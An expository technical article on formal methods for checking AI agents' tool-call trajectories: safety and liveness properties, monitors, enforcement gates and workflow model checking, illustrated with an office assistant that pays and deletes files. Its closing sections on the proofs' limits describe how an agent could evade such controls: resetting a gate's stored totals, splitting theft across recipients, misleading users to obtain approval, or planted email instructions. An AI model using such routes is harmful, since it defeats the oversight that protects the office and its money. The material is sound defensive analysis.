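# Runtime verification, model checking and reachability analysis for AI agents: what can be guaranteed about an agent's trajectory

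## Agents, trajectories and three ways to check them

An AI agent is a program in which a learned model, usually a language model, chooses actions and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Agents now write software, answer customers, move money and operate devices. Much of what can go wrong depends on the order and combination of their actions. For example, an agent might delete a file before anyone has agreed to lose it. Runtime verification, model checking and reachability analysis are methods for checking a whole sequence of actions (a trajectory, or trace) against a stated rule. Computer scientists and control engineers developed them for operating systems, circuits and aircraft, well before language models were used as agents. The methods differ in the information they require about a system and in what they prove about it. Both differences matter for agents, because nobody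 can write down a compact mathematical description of how the model chooses.

### The agent loop

The program around the model is fairly simple. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is an action through an interface, such as running a command or sending an email. The program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

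Anthropic's Claude models run in the same kind of loop. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a model asked to fix failing tests runs the test suite and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success.

An agent's tool calls can be checked because each one passes through ordinary code before it takes effect. Anthropic's software lets a developer attach a function, called a "hook", that inspects a proposed call and can reject it. The run continues after a rejection. The model receives a refusal message instead of a result and typically tries a different approach, so blocking one action changes which actions come later.

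A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the transcript nears that limit, the program replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the session may be lost in the process. A user who typed "never delete anything without asking me" at the start cannot rely on that sentence still being in the transcript two hundred calls later. A checking program attached to a hook runs outside the transcript, so it can keep its own record.

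The usual way to gain confidence in such a program is to run it on a sample of tasks and count the failures. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) notes that simulation and testing find faults but cannot cover every scenario, so they give no formal guarantee. An agent with twenty tools can make a sequence of ten calls in about ten trillion ways, even ignoring differences in recipients, amounts and file names. If the agent breaks some rule in one run out of 10,000, a thousand independent test runs will show no violation with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, yet an office that uses the agent 100,000 times should expect around ten violations. Thirty thousand test runs would cut the chance of seeing no violation to about 5%, but passing them still wouldn't prove that the agent never breaks the rule. The calculation also assumes that the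 tests resemble real use. They may not, because an agent reads untrusted text, and an attacker can deliberately create a case the tests left out by planting an instruction in an email.

### An office assistant with four rules

Consider an office assistant with access to a company's mail, files and bank account. It can read and send messages, transfer money and delete things. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of the rules that a program can impose on an agent, works with a similar assistant, and the second and fourth of these rules follow Ray's:

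- R1: the assistant deletes no object unless someone has earlier approved the deletion of that object.
- R2: its transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a fixed cap in one day.
- R3: every payment eventually receives a confirmation.
- R4: it sends no personal data to a recipient outside an approved list.

A checker that sees only the pending call cannot decide R1 or R2. With a cap of €1,000, a €200 transfer is fine at nine in the morning but breaks R2 at noon if €900 has gone to the same recipient in between. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) point out that attacks, too, are rarely visible in any single call, because a deletion is dangerous when no one approved it and a transfer when the payee's details came from the wrong place. R3 is harder in another way, because it concerns the future. R4 needs little history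 but depends on what a text means. A program can add up transfers exactly, but as Ray stresses, only a fallible judge, in practice often another learned model, can decide whether a message contains personal data.

### Traces, safety and liveness

Kekatos and colleagues treat an agent's trace as the sequence of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, excluding the model's internal reasoning. Before a program can check a trace, someone has to reduce each step to predicates, which are yes-or-no facts such as "this step deletes file A" or "this step approves the deletion of file A". The choice of predicates determines which rules one can state.

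It also determines how far the answer can be trusted. One recorded run in STAC, a collection of attacks on agents, contains four calls: a database search, a read, a call named `confirm_for_deletion` and a deletion. Kekatos and colleagues' translation drops the first two calls and keeps an approval followed by a destructive action, so a rule in the style of R1 raises no alarm. But the agent itself made the `confirm_for_deletion` call, and the translation counts it as an approval because it recognises approvals by keywords. The formula therefore holds, but this doesn't show that anybody approved the deletion.

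*Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, distinguishes a property, which is a set of traces, from a specification, which is a text that denotes such a set. An English rule may be ambiguous between several sets. For example, R1 as worded above leaves open whether one approval covers two deletions of a file if someone restores it in between. Writing the rule in a formal language requires choosing one reading.

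The most important division among properties comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a program that stops simply repeats its last state for ever. A property P is a safety property if every execution that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the damage. In symbols, with σᵢ for the first i states of an execution σ:

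if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β.

R1 fits the definition. Once the assistant has deleted file B without approval, no later good conduct makes the trace acceptable. R2 and R4 are safety properties too. A liveness property is one that no finite beginning can rule out:

for every finite sequence α there is an infinite continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

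R3 is of this type as long as a confirmation always remains possible, because a payment may still be confirmed however long it has gone unconfirmed. Alpern and Schneider use "leads-to" for the pattern in which any event of one type must eventually be followed by an event of another. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, had already identified it as the right notion of correctness for an operating system, which never finishes and must answer every request.

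Many ordinary rules mix the two. "The assistant changes nothing until the user confirms the plan, and the user does confirm it" combines a ban on early changes (safety) with a requirement that the confirmation eventually comes (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. An engineer can therefore separate out the safety part, whose violations show up in finite time. That part matters most for agents because, by Ray's results, a program that must allow or refuse each irreversible call on the spot cannot enforce R3. A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "Every payment receives a confirmation within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a violation is visible once the 24 hours run out. However, someone must choose the deadline, and the trace must carry reliable clock times.

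### The rules as formulas

Linear temporal logic, which grew out of Pnueli's work, adds a few operators to ordinary logic so that a formula can refer to other steps of a trace. Four of them are enough here:

- G φ ("always"): φ holds at this step and at every later one.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at this step or at some later one.
- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- O φ ("once in the past"): φ holds at this step or held at some earlier one.

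Some authors draw boxes, diamonds and circles instead of letters. With an arrow for "if … then", two of the assistant's rules become:

R1: for every object x, G (delete(x) → O approved(x))

R3: for every payment p, G (pay(p) → F confirmed(p))

The basic logic cannot express "for every object" because it has no variables for data. Kekatos and colleagues use a first-order extension that has such variables and can also limit how far back an approval counts. Without a limit, O approved(x) stays true forever once someone has approved x, so an approval from last spring would permit a deletion today. A rule that uses X to require the confirmation at the next step would also fail whenever the assistant read a message in between.

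An example trace has five steps. The assistant reads a message, the user approves deleting file A, and the assistant then deletes file A, pays invoice 17 and deletes file B.

| Step | Event | R1 | R3, if the run ends here | R3, with the future open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read(message) | not broken | true | undecided |
| 2 | approved(A) | not broken | true | undecided |
| 3 | delete(A) | not broken | true | undecided |
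| 4 | pay(17) | not broken | false | undecided |
| 5 | delete(B) | broken | false | undecided |

For R1, only the steps that delete something matter, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. At step 3, the check searches the earlier steps and finds approved(A) at step 2. At step 5, it finds no approved(B), so R1 is violated, and no later step can change that.

R3 gets two columns because there are two ways to apply a formula about the future to a trace that has stopped. The first treats the trace as complete, so an unconfirmed payment makes R3 false. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define satisfaction this way in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of the field, reasoning that an agent's plan is a finite sequence. The second treats the trace as the beginning of something longer and returns true or false only when every possible continuation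 would give the same verdict. Leucker and Schallhart (2008) prefer this reading in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* and call the remaining cases inconclusive. Under this reading R3 never gets a final verdict, because even if the bank confirms invoice 17 at step 6, the assistant may make another payment at step 7 that is never confirmed. R1 can't come out true mid-run either; the most a monitor can report is that it hasn't been broken. The three-valued reading seems safer while an agent is still running. The choice is less clear for a finished run, because the bank may confirm a payment two days after the assistant has stopped, and somebody has to decide when the record closes.

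### What each method takes in and returns

Runtime verification checks one trace against a specification. It uses a monitor, which Leucker and Schallhart define as something that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. Tools usually generate the monitor from a formula. It can work offline, on recorded runs, or online, step by step during a run. An online monitor should not need to store the whole history. For R1 it only has to store a set of approved objects, and for R2 one running total per recipient and day. Runtime verification needs no description of the system that produced the trace, which makes it attractive for agents, because their language model is a black box to most people who deploy it. Pure runtime verification only detects violations. A monitor that can also block or replace a proposed call before it takes effect is a gate, which other authors call a "shield" or "guardrail".

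Model checking takes a specification and a mathematical model of the system, and returns either "true" or a counterexample, which is a run of the model that breaks the specification. The model consists of a set of states, usually finite, the possible transitions between them, and a record of which predicates hold in each state. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), a Turing Award lecture by the field's founders, describes an exhaustive search of this structure. A common version builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, runs it in parallel with the model and looks for a run that both allow. To model the office assistant, we can replace the language model with a free choice of any tool call at each step. The search then finds a violation of R1 in which the first step is a deletion. If the model also includes a gate, the search finds no violation,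 and this result holds for any language model. The main obstacle is the number of states. If each file is either unapproved, approved or deleted, twelve files give about half a million states and twenty give 3.5 billion, while plain enumeration can handle around a million, according to the lecture. Much of the field's work is on getting around this limit, for instance by exploiting symmetry. R1 treats all files alike, so a model with a single file is enough here.

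Reachability analysis takes a description of how a system's state changes, a set of starting states and a set of allowed inputs or disturbances. It returns the set of states that the system can get to, usually over a fixed period. Althoff and colleagues explain that, for many types of system, no algorithm can find this set exactly in finitely many steps. The tools therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the assistant makes at most ten transfers a day to a recipient, none above €50. The day's total then lies between €0 and €500, which proves R2 for a cap of €600. It doesn't show whether R2 holds for a cap of €400, since the real invoices may all be for €20. The analysis can also work backwards from the unsafe states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*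 (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One steers as well as it can to avoid a breach, the other is treated as a worst-case disturbance, and the method computes every position from which a breach could still follow. It also produces a steering rule that keeps the first aircraft out of danger, provided it starts outside that set. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six.

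### Four meanings of "guarantee"

Papers and product pages use "guarantee" for at least four claims of very different strengths: that this run has not broken the rule so far, that no run behind this gate can break it, that no run of this model can break it, and that the probability of a violation is at most some stated number.

A monitor establishes the claim about a single run. In the five-step trace above, an online monitor could correctly have reported "R1 not broken" after step 4, one step before the assistant deleted file B. That verdict is exact for past steps but doesn't show whether the next call will break the rule. It also depends on a complete trace. If the assistant can delete files without leaving an entry in the trace, the monitor will miss those deletions and keep reporting "R1 not broken".

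The claim about a gate covers future runs and is proved by induction, using the kind of argument Pnueli set out for programs. The proof shows that a condition holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. For R2, the day's total starts at zero, and the gate passes a transfer only if the total plus the new amount stays within the cap. The total therefore never exceeds the cap, even if an attacker controls every proposal the language model makes. This proof assumes that the predicates are right (here, that the running total is accurate) and that every effect the agent can have passes through the gate, which is called complete mediation. The second assumption fails easily. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If the office assistant can also pay by company card through another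 tool, the proof still holds for bank transfers, but total spending can exceed R2's cap. For R4, the weak point is the predicate, because a gate that relies on a fallible judge of personal data lets through whatever the judge misses.

A gate guarantee also does not imply that the assistant is useful, since a gate that blocks every call keeps all four rules but prevents the assistant from doing any work. Dantas and colleagues therefore measure enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly while its actions satisfy the specification.

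A claim proved about a model may not hold for the running program if the two differ. For example, a model checker may prove R1 for an assistant whose "archive" tool, in the model, only moves files. If the real tool also erases old versions, the proof is still valid for the model but no longer covers the assistant that the office uses. Leucker and Schallhart recommend combining model checking with a monitor that checks the proof's assumptions while the program runs.

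A probability bound limits how likely a violation is but doesn't rule it out. It is often the only option for rules like R4, which have no exact predicate. Ray derives a bound on the chance that a gate's fallible judge misses a violating call. The bound holds if the violating calls in use resemble those in the calibration data, and sometimes the gate can meet it only by blocking everything. For an office that starts 2,000 runs a day, a bound of one violation per 1,000 runs still allows up to two violations a day on average, and it no longer holds if someone starts writing emails designed to fool the judge.

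## What a monitor can decide and what a gate can enforce: the theorems

Computer scientists developed most of the theory of monitors and gates between 1985 and 2013 for operating systems, downloaded code and access control. In 2026 Ray adapted it to agents that call tools. For a rule that describes a set of traces, the theory determines whether a monitor can ever reach a verdict and whether a gate can guarantee the rule. The results are favorable for R1 (no deletion without approval) and R2 (the daily cap on transfers), but unfavorable for R3 (every payment is eventually confirmed). Adding a deadline to R3 helps less than one might expect.

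### Verdicts on an unfinished run

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) turns the three-valued reading from the previous section into a procedure for building monitors. It calls a finite trace bad if every infinite continuation breaks the rule, and good if every one satisfies it. The monitor reports "false" on a bad trace, "true" on a good one and "?" on any other.

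The tool by Bauer and colleagues builds the monitor from the formula and its negation. A standard translation turns each into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying it. In both automata, the tool marks the states from which at least one infinite continuation is accepted. If the events so far lead to no marked state in the formula's automaton, no future can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is "false". If they lead to no marked state in the negation's automaton, no future can violate the formula, and the verdict is "true". The tool runs the two automata side by side and merges redundant states to produce a single monitor, which reports a violation at the first step that makes it unavoidable. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but for the real specifications they tried, the number of states was in the same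 range as the formula's length.

One of their examples is a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. R1 for a single file A has nearly the same form, with deletion in place of the thread and approval in place of initialisation. (The C++ rule also demands that initialisation happens at some point, but that never changes the verdict on a finite trace.) The monitor has three states:

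| State | Verdict | On approved(A) | On delete(A) | On any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | ? | go to "cleared" | go to "broken" | stay |
| cleared | true | stay | stay | stay |
| broken | false | stay | stay | stay |

R1 covers every object, so the full monitor runs one copy of this machine per object. In the five-step trace from the previous section, the copy for file A moves to "cleared" at step 2 and stays there when the assistant deletes the file. The copy for file B moves to "broken" at step 5, when the assistant deletes that file without approval. One copy in "broken" makes the verdict "false" for the whole run. A verdict of "true" would require every copy to be in "cleared", so the monitor cannot return it as long as the assistant may come across another file.

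The table assumes that one approval covers all later deletions of the file. If an approval covers only one deletion, delete(A) has to lead from "cleared" back to "waiting". The verdict in "cleared" then changes to "?", because an unapproved second deletion may follow.

No finite trace settles the verdict on R3, so the same construction yields a machine with a single state, labelled "?". Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" if no continuation can make it good or bad. Following Pnueli and Zaks (2006), they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly traces. Every safety property is monitorable. For R3 even the empty trace is ugly, so there is no reason to run a monitor for it. Such rules are common in practice. Of 97 usable formulas from a survey of real specifications, 43 or 44 (the paper gives both figures) produced a monitor that can only output "?".

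A rule is monitorable if some verdict always remains possible, but this does not guarantee that every violation will be detected. "R1 and R3", taken as one rule, is monitorable because any trace that has not yet broken it could still do so through an unapproved deletion. Yet its monitor will never report a missing confirmation. Bauer and colleagues also construct a monitorable rule for which two infinite runs both produce "?" for ever, although one run obeys the rule and the other breaks it. This cannot happen with a safety property, because every violation eventually shows, so if the monitor never reports one, the rule held. When choosing rules for an agent, the useful test is therefore whether every violation shows in finite time.

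### Halting a program and editing its actions

A monitor that reports the deletion of file B after it has happened is of limited use. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered a monitor that watches another program's steps and terminates the program just before a forbidden one, and showed that it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor sees only one run, so the policy must judge each run on its own. The monitor can't let a forbidden beginning pass because later steps might repair it, since the program might stop before then. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these three conditions is a safety property, as Alpern and Schneider had defined the term fifteen years earlier.

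The condition about single runs excludes some rules that matter for agents. Suppose the office wants the assistant's messages to reveal nothing about a confidential file. Whether a message reveals anything depends on what the assistant would have written if the file had contained something else, which no single run shows. Schneider observes that monitors claimed to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as "Send nothing after reading the file", which also blocks harmless messages.

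Another of Schneider's examples comes close to R3. After a customer pays for a service, the policy forbids the seller to do anything except deliver it. A monitor can enforce this policy, but the seller may still stop without delivering. The stronger policy, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property.

An engineer can write R1 and R2 as separate Schneider monitors and run them in series to enforce both. But not every safety property is enforceable, because the monitor must be able to stop whatever would cause the violation. It cannot enforce a deadline, for example, because it cannot stop time from passing.

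Halting is a crude response, and an agent's gate usually lets the run continue. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat the monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program attempts and outputs a possibly different sequence. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add some, and an edit automaton can do both. Ligatti and colleagues require each of them to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that a run which already obeys the policy keeps its meaning.

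How much the extra editing powers add depends on how strictly one reads "keeps its meaning". Under the strict reading, the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before it looks at the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, under this reading, a monitor with all the editing powers can enforce safety properties and no others on a program that may attempt any actions in any order. If the monitor changes a sequence of actions that could still become a compliant run, it will have wrongly altered that run.

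Editing does help under a looser reading, where the output only has to be equivalent to the input. For example, a policy might require an authenticated login on a system where an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. The monitor drops the unauthenticated login and waits. If the authenticated login follows, the effect is the same as if the monitor had not intervened. If it doesn't, the monitor has still blocked the forbidden login. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) reports in its survey of earlier work that later research found that the properties edit automata can enforce by holding actions back, called renewal properties, make up four of the six classes in a standard classification.

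The strict reading mostly fits agents. Ligatti and colleagues consider it the right one for interactive programs that need the result of an action before they can continue. A tool-calling agent is such a program. If a gate holds back a database search, the model has no result to work with.

One way around the limit does carry over. The theorem concerns programs that may attempt anything, and Ligatti and colleagues show that even a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce more when something else constrains what the program does. In their example, a tool has inserted a command at every exit point of the program to close whatever is still open, so the monitor can safely let the program open things. The office could similarly build a payment tool that requests the confirmation itself and repeats the request until it receives one. R3 would then depend on the tool's code and the bank,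 and no longer on the language model's behavior.

### The theorem for tool-using agents

Ray's version starts from actions that carry data, such as a transfer with a recipient and an amount, so there are infinitely many possible actions. A gate is a computable function

g(h, a, Π(h, a)) ∈ {allow, block, replace with a′}

where h is the history of actions that have taken effect, a is the proposed action, and Π(h, a) is a fixed list of yes-or-no answers about them, for instance whether a message contains personal data. The gate has to answer before the action takes effect and cannot take the answer back. A blocked action leaves no mark on h.

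Ray calls a gate sound if, for every possible stream of proposals, the actions that take effect never break the policy. A gate is transparent if it passes every action of a compliant stream unchanged and in its turn. Enforcing a policy requires both properties, because a gate that blocks everything is sound and a gate that allows everything is transparent.

One term needs care. Ray's "good prefix" is any finite trace that has not yet broken the policy, a much weaker notion than the good trace of Bauer and colleagues, which can never be broken at all. "Unbroken trace" is a less confusing name for it. The theorem then reads:

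A gate can enforce a nonempty policy P if and only if P is a safety property and an automaton of the gate's type recognises the unbroken traces of P.

These automata have finitely many control states, a few registers that store data, and counters attached to keys such as recipients. For R2, the automaton keeps a separate counter for each recipient on each day.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and computes the state each proposed action would lead to. If that state is broken, the gate blocks the action and the automaton stays in its current state. The gate for R2 in the previous section, which checks each transfer against a running total, works this way. Such a gate is sound because any violation of a safety property occurs within a finite trace, and the gate never lets such a trace occur. It is transparent because a compliant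 stream never proposes a step into a broken state.

The other direction shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties, and R3 illustrates the argument. Suppose a gate enforces R3 and receives a doomed stream in which the assistant pays invoice 17 and then reads messages forever. The gate has to allow the payment, since it might be the beginning of a compliant run. After the payment and, say, fifty reads, the assistant proposes another read. The history is identical to that of a compliant run in which the confirmation arrives a little later, and on that run transparency requires the gate to allow the read. The gate's decision depends only on the history, the proposal and the list of answers, which are the same in both cases, so it allows the read here too. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the gate lets the whole doomed stream through. This breaks R3, so the gate is not sound.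 Any policy that is not a safety property has a doomed stream like this one, which breaks the policy even though every finite prefix of it could have continued into a compliant run.

The remaining step is to find the automaton, which the gate already contains. The procedure runs the gate on a finite trace as if an agent were proposing the actions one by one, and rejects the trace at the first output other than "allow". It accepts every unbroken trace because the gate is transparent and rejects every broken one because the gate is sound.

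Ray considers several more powerful gates and finds that none escapes the limit. A gate with unlimited computing power can still enforce only safety properties, specifically those for which a program can decide whether a finite trace has violated the property. Letting the gate make random choices or replace actions doesn't extend what it can enforce, though replacing actions can make blocking less disruptive for the user. The result also covers gates that refer doubtful cases to a person, but only if that person always returns a safe action. Ray makes no claim about people who err.

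Ray uses the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm" to show that gates are strictly weaker than edit automata. An edit automaton enforces the rule by buffering each payment until the program issues the confirmation. A gate must decide on the payment when the agent proposes it. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it alters the compliant run "pay, confirm". Ray attributes the difference to the edit automaton's ability to delay actions, which a gate over irreversible actions lacks.

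Even with a buffer, a gate could not enforce R3 in the office. A bank confirms only payments it has received, so a payment held until it is confirmed would never be sent. If "confirm" instead means that a manager clicks a button, the office can require the click before the payment. That rule is a safety property of the same kind as R1, and a gate can enforce it.

Strictly speaking, the theorem rules out enforcing R3 exactly. A gate that refuses all payments does satisfy R3, but it leaves the assistant unable to pay anybody. A gate can prevent an act but cannot cause one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports an example of this limit in agents that carry out multi-step projects on request. The gate in that paper stops an agent from repeating a finished step without authorisation or carrying out a cancelled one, which eliminates those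 errors, but the agent can still fail to carry out steps that it should.

### Checking whether a rule set can ever block anything

Real rule sets grow long. The benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026), an agent monitor with machine-checked proofs about its policy, has 24 rules plus many allowlists and exemptions. In a set that size, a misspelt tool name can leave a rule that never applies. A natural first check is therefore whether the rule set forbids any sequence of actions at all.

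Ray proves that no algorithm can determine beforehand, for every rule set, whether the gate will ever block an action, if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. The proof builds on Minsky's result that a machine with two such counters can imitate any computer program. Given a program, one writes a rule set in which each action of a certain type advances the program by one instruction and the forbidden state is the program's halt. The rule set then forbids something exactly if the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program. A gate can still enforce such a rule set, because it only has to carry out one instruction per action.

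Ray then restricts the rules to make the question decidable. Counters may only increase. A test may compare one counter, with or without the proposed amount, to a fixed number, but not to another counter. A rule about recipients may depend only on the recipient named in the action, and the separate parts of the rule set may not refer to each other. Under these restrictions the question is in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory at most polynomial in the length of the input, though it may take exponential time.

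Two simplifications make this possible. First, the counter never decreases, so with a cap of €1,000 in whole euros, all totals above 1,000 are equivalent. The analysis therefore needs only 1,002 values, from 0 to 1,000 and one for "over the cap". Second, recipients don't affect one another, so analysing a single recipient is enough to find any violation, however many recipients the assistant deals with.

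The restricted language can still express many of the rules an office wants: caps per recipient, quotas, authentication before access, and a ban on the assistant sending anything once the user has revoked its permission. It can also express R1, with one flag per file. A gate for such rules takes little compute, because the time to look up a recipient grows with the logarithm of the number on record. The language cannot express "Refunds to a customer never exceed that customer's payments", because that rule compares two counters. Ray warns that such comparisons can restore the full power of counters that go down. A gate could easily enforce the refund rule, but the PSPACE result does not guarantee that a tool can analyse a rule set containing it.

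R2 keeps a separate counter for each day, so it needs no reset at midnight, but it also relies on a trusted clock to date each transfer. If the agent could set the date itself, it could start a new total whenever it used up the old one.

### Deadlines

A monitor cannot enforce "every payment is confirmed within 24 hours", even though this is a safety property and so meets Schneider's necessary condition for enforceability. Schneider noted that a monitor cannot guarantee access to a resource within a given number of seconds, because it can stop a program but not the passage of time. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) developed this remark into a theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock.

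They compare two rules with a limit of three ticks. The first forbids logins for three ticks after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by detecting the failure, counting the ticks and blocking logins in the meantime. The second requires every request to lead to a delivery within three ticks. A transparent monitor must accept a request followed by three ticks, because the delivery may still come before the fourth. If the fourth tick comes first, the rule is broken, and the monitor cannot prevent this because it cannot block a tick.

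Basin and colleagues conclude that an enforceable rule must satisfy a stronger condition than ordinary safety, namely that every violation happens at an action the monitor can prevent. R2 meets this condition even though it involves the date, because only a transfer can push a total over the cap. R3 with a 24-hour limit fails it, because the violation happens when the 24 hours run out, and the monitor cannot prevent time from passing. For policies that a finite automaton can describe, a program can decide whether the condition holds and, if so, construct the monitor. Deciding whether the condition holds is PSPACE-complete for these policies and undecidable for the larger class of context-free languages.

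The clock is only one example of an event that a gate cannot control. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a mathematical account of when people may rely on AI systems, includes the same limit in its definition of a safeguard. A safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and it can base its decisions only on what it observes. The office assistant does not control incoming mail, the bank's decisions or deletions by human colleagues.

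A deadline counted in actions behaves differently. If the confirmation must arrive before the assistant has carried out more than ten further actions, the gate allows ten more and then blocks everything until the confirmation arrives. This enforces the rule exactly, but like Schneider's seller who stops, the assistant may stand idle forever while the payment stays unconfirmed. Unless the rule exempts messages to the bank, the gate also blocks the reminder that might have produced the confirmation.

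Whether a limit can be enforced also depends on which actions it counts. If it counts attempted actions, blocking does not prevent a violation, because the agent keeps running after a refusal and refused actions also use up the limit. Schneider makes the corresponding point about programs, where a limit on execution steps can be enforced by ending the run but not by letting the program try another step. The rule must therefore count only actions that take effect, or the gate must be able to terminate the agent.

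Another option is to restrict what the assistant may do without a confirmation, rather than try to force one. The rule "No new payment while an earlier one has gone unconfirmed for more than 24 hours" has the same form as the login rule. The gate observes the clock and can refuse the payment.

| Version of R3 | Safety property? | Enforceable by a gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | no | no |
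| Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours | yes | no, because the gate cannot block time |
| No more than ten further actions take effect before the confirmation | yes | yes, but the assistant may freeze |
| No new payment while one is unconfirmed after 24 hours | yes | yes |

An office should probably choose the last version. It limits the damage from a missing confirmation to one day's payments, and a person can follow up with the bank while the assistant carries on with other work.

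### What the proofs leave out of account

None of these proofs depends on the model's weights, training or motives. Soundness covers every possible stream of proposals, whether it comes from a well-meaning model, a model following an instruction planted in an email, or a random number generator. The proof for R2 therefore still holds if a newer model replaces the current one, or if the current one turns out to have been trying to steal money.

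The proofs also don't show what the model will try, or limit what it does within the rules. R2 caps the transfers to each recipient, so a model trying to steal could send €1,000 to each of twenty accounts and move €20,000 in a day without breaking it. It could also get approval under R1 by giving the user a misleading description of a file. Someone who foresees such a scheme can add a rule against it, such as a cap on total transfers. For schemes that nobody has foreseen, the model's motives matter as much as they would without a gate.

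The theorems also do not guarantee usefulness. Transparency protects a stream that is compliant from beginning to end, but there is no corresponding guarantee about what happens after a block. Ray's model treats a block as having no consequences, leaving out delays, retries and the refusal message that the language model then reads. This does not affect soundness, but in Ray's reruns with a live agent, blocking changed what the agent did next.

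The proofs also assume that the gate's inputs are correct, so they don't cover R4 as long as a fallible judge has to recognise personal data. Even a predicate as simple as "sends a message" can be defined incorrectly. Schneider points out that a system may have many ways of sending a message, some of them well hidden, and that the definition has to include them all.

Finally, the agent must not be able to tamper with the gate. Schneider states this condition for ordinary programs, as do Ligatti and colleagues. It deserves more attention with agents because many of them can run commands. If the running totals for R2 are stored in a file on a machine where the assistant can run commands, the assistant can reset them to zero, and the gate will keep approving transfers that break the cap.

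## Exhaustive search of a model: workflows and language-model policies

A gate stops a forbidden deletion when the assistant proposes it. If someone has written down the steps the assistant can take, a model checker can determine before the first run whether it could ever propose one. Many agent frameworks already have developers write these steps down as a workflow graph.

### R1 on a workflow with a shortcut

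Suppose the office confines its assistant to a workflow for clearing out old files. The assistant reads a request about file A, and a routing step picks one of two branches. On the normal branch, the user approves the deletion, then the assistant deletes the file and writes a report. The urgent branch, which somebody added later, goes straight from routing to deletion. The graph has five nodes (read, route, approve, delete, report) and five edges.

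The checker looks for a run that breaks R1, so it starts from the rule's negation, "at some point the assistant deletes A without earlier approval". The three-state monitor from the previous section already recognises these runs, because exactly these runs take it to "broken". The checker then forms the product of the graph and the monitor, in which each state pairs a workflow node with a monitor state. From each pair, it follows every edge out of its workflow node and updates the monitor with the event at the new node.

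| Order found | Workflow node | Monitor state | Reached from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | waiting | start |
| 2 | route | waiting | 1 |
| 3 | approve | cleared | 2 |
| 4 | delete | broken | 2 |

The search stops at the fourth pair, and tracing that pair back gives the counterexample read, route, delete. If the developer removes the shortcut and repeats the search, it runs out of new pairs after five, none of them "broken". This proves R1 for every run of this workflow. The search would still work if the report step led back to the start for another request. The workflow would then have infinitely many runs, but five nodes and three monitor states can form only fifteen pairs.

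R3 (every payment is eventually confirmed) needs a different search, because no single step breaks it. A run that breaks R3 goes on forever with some payment unconfirmed, and in a finite product an endless run must return to a pair it has already visited. The checker therefore searches for a reachable cycle on which the confirmation never arrives. If the workflow requests confirmation from the bank, waits and requests it again, the counterexample is a payment followed by this loop repeating forever. So a model checker can decide R3 for a model, even though no gate can enforce it. If we assume that the bank always answers eventually, the counterexample disappears, but the proof then applies to the real system only if that assumption is true.

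### Workflows that developers draw

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for four agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. The tool extracts the graph from the framework's own objects, so nobody has to translate the workflow by hand. It labels each node by type, such as tool, model call, router or human step, compiles each rule into an automaton, and searches the product of the graph and the automaton. The paper proves that if the search finds no violation, no execution of the graph violates the rule. This holds because the search follows every path in the graph, including paths that the router's conditions would never allow. For the same reason, some reported violations cannot happen in practice, and the paper does not measure how many.

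Their rule language has no operators for the past, so it cannot express R1 directly. One of their sample rules, "deploy → F approve", is meant to ensure that deployments are approved, but an approval that comes after the deployment satisfies it. Their automaton registers a violation only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never seeks approval also passes.

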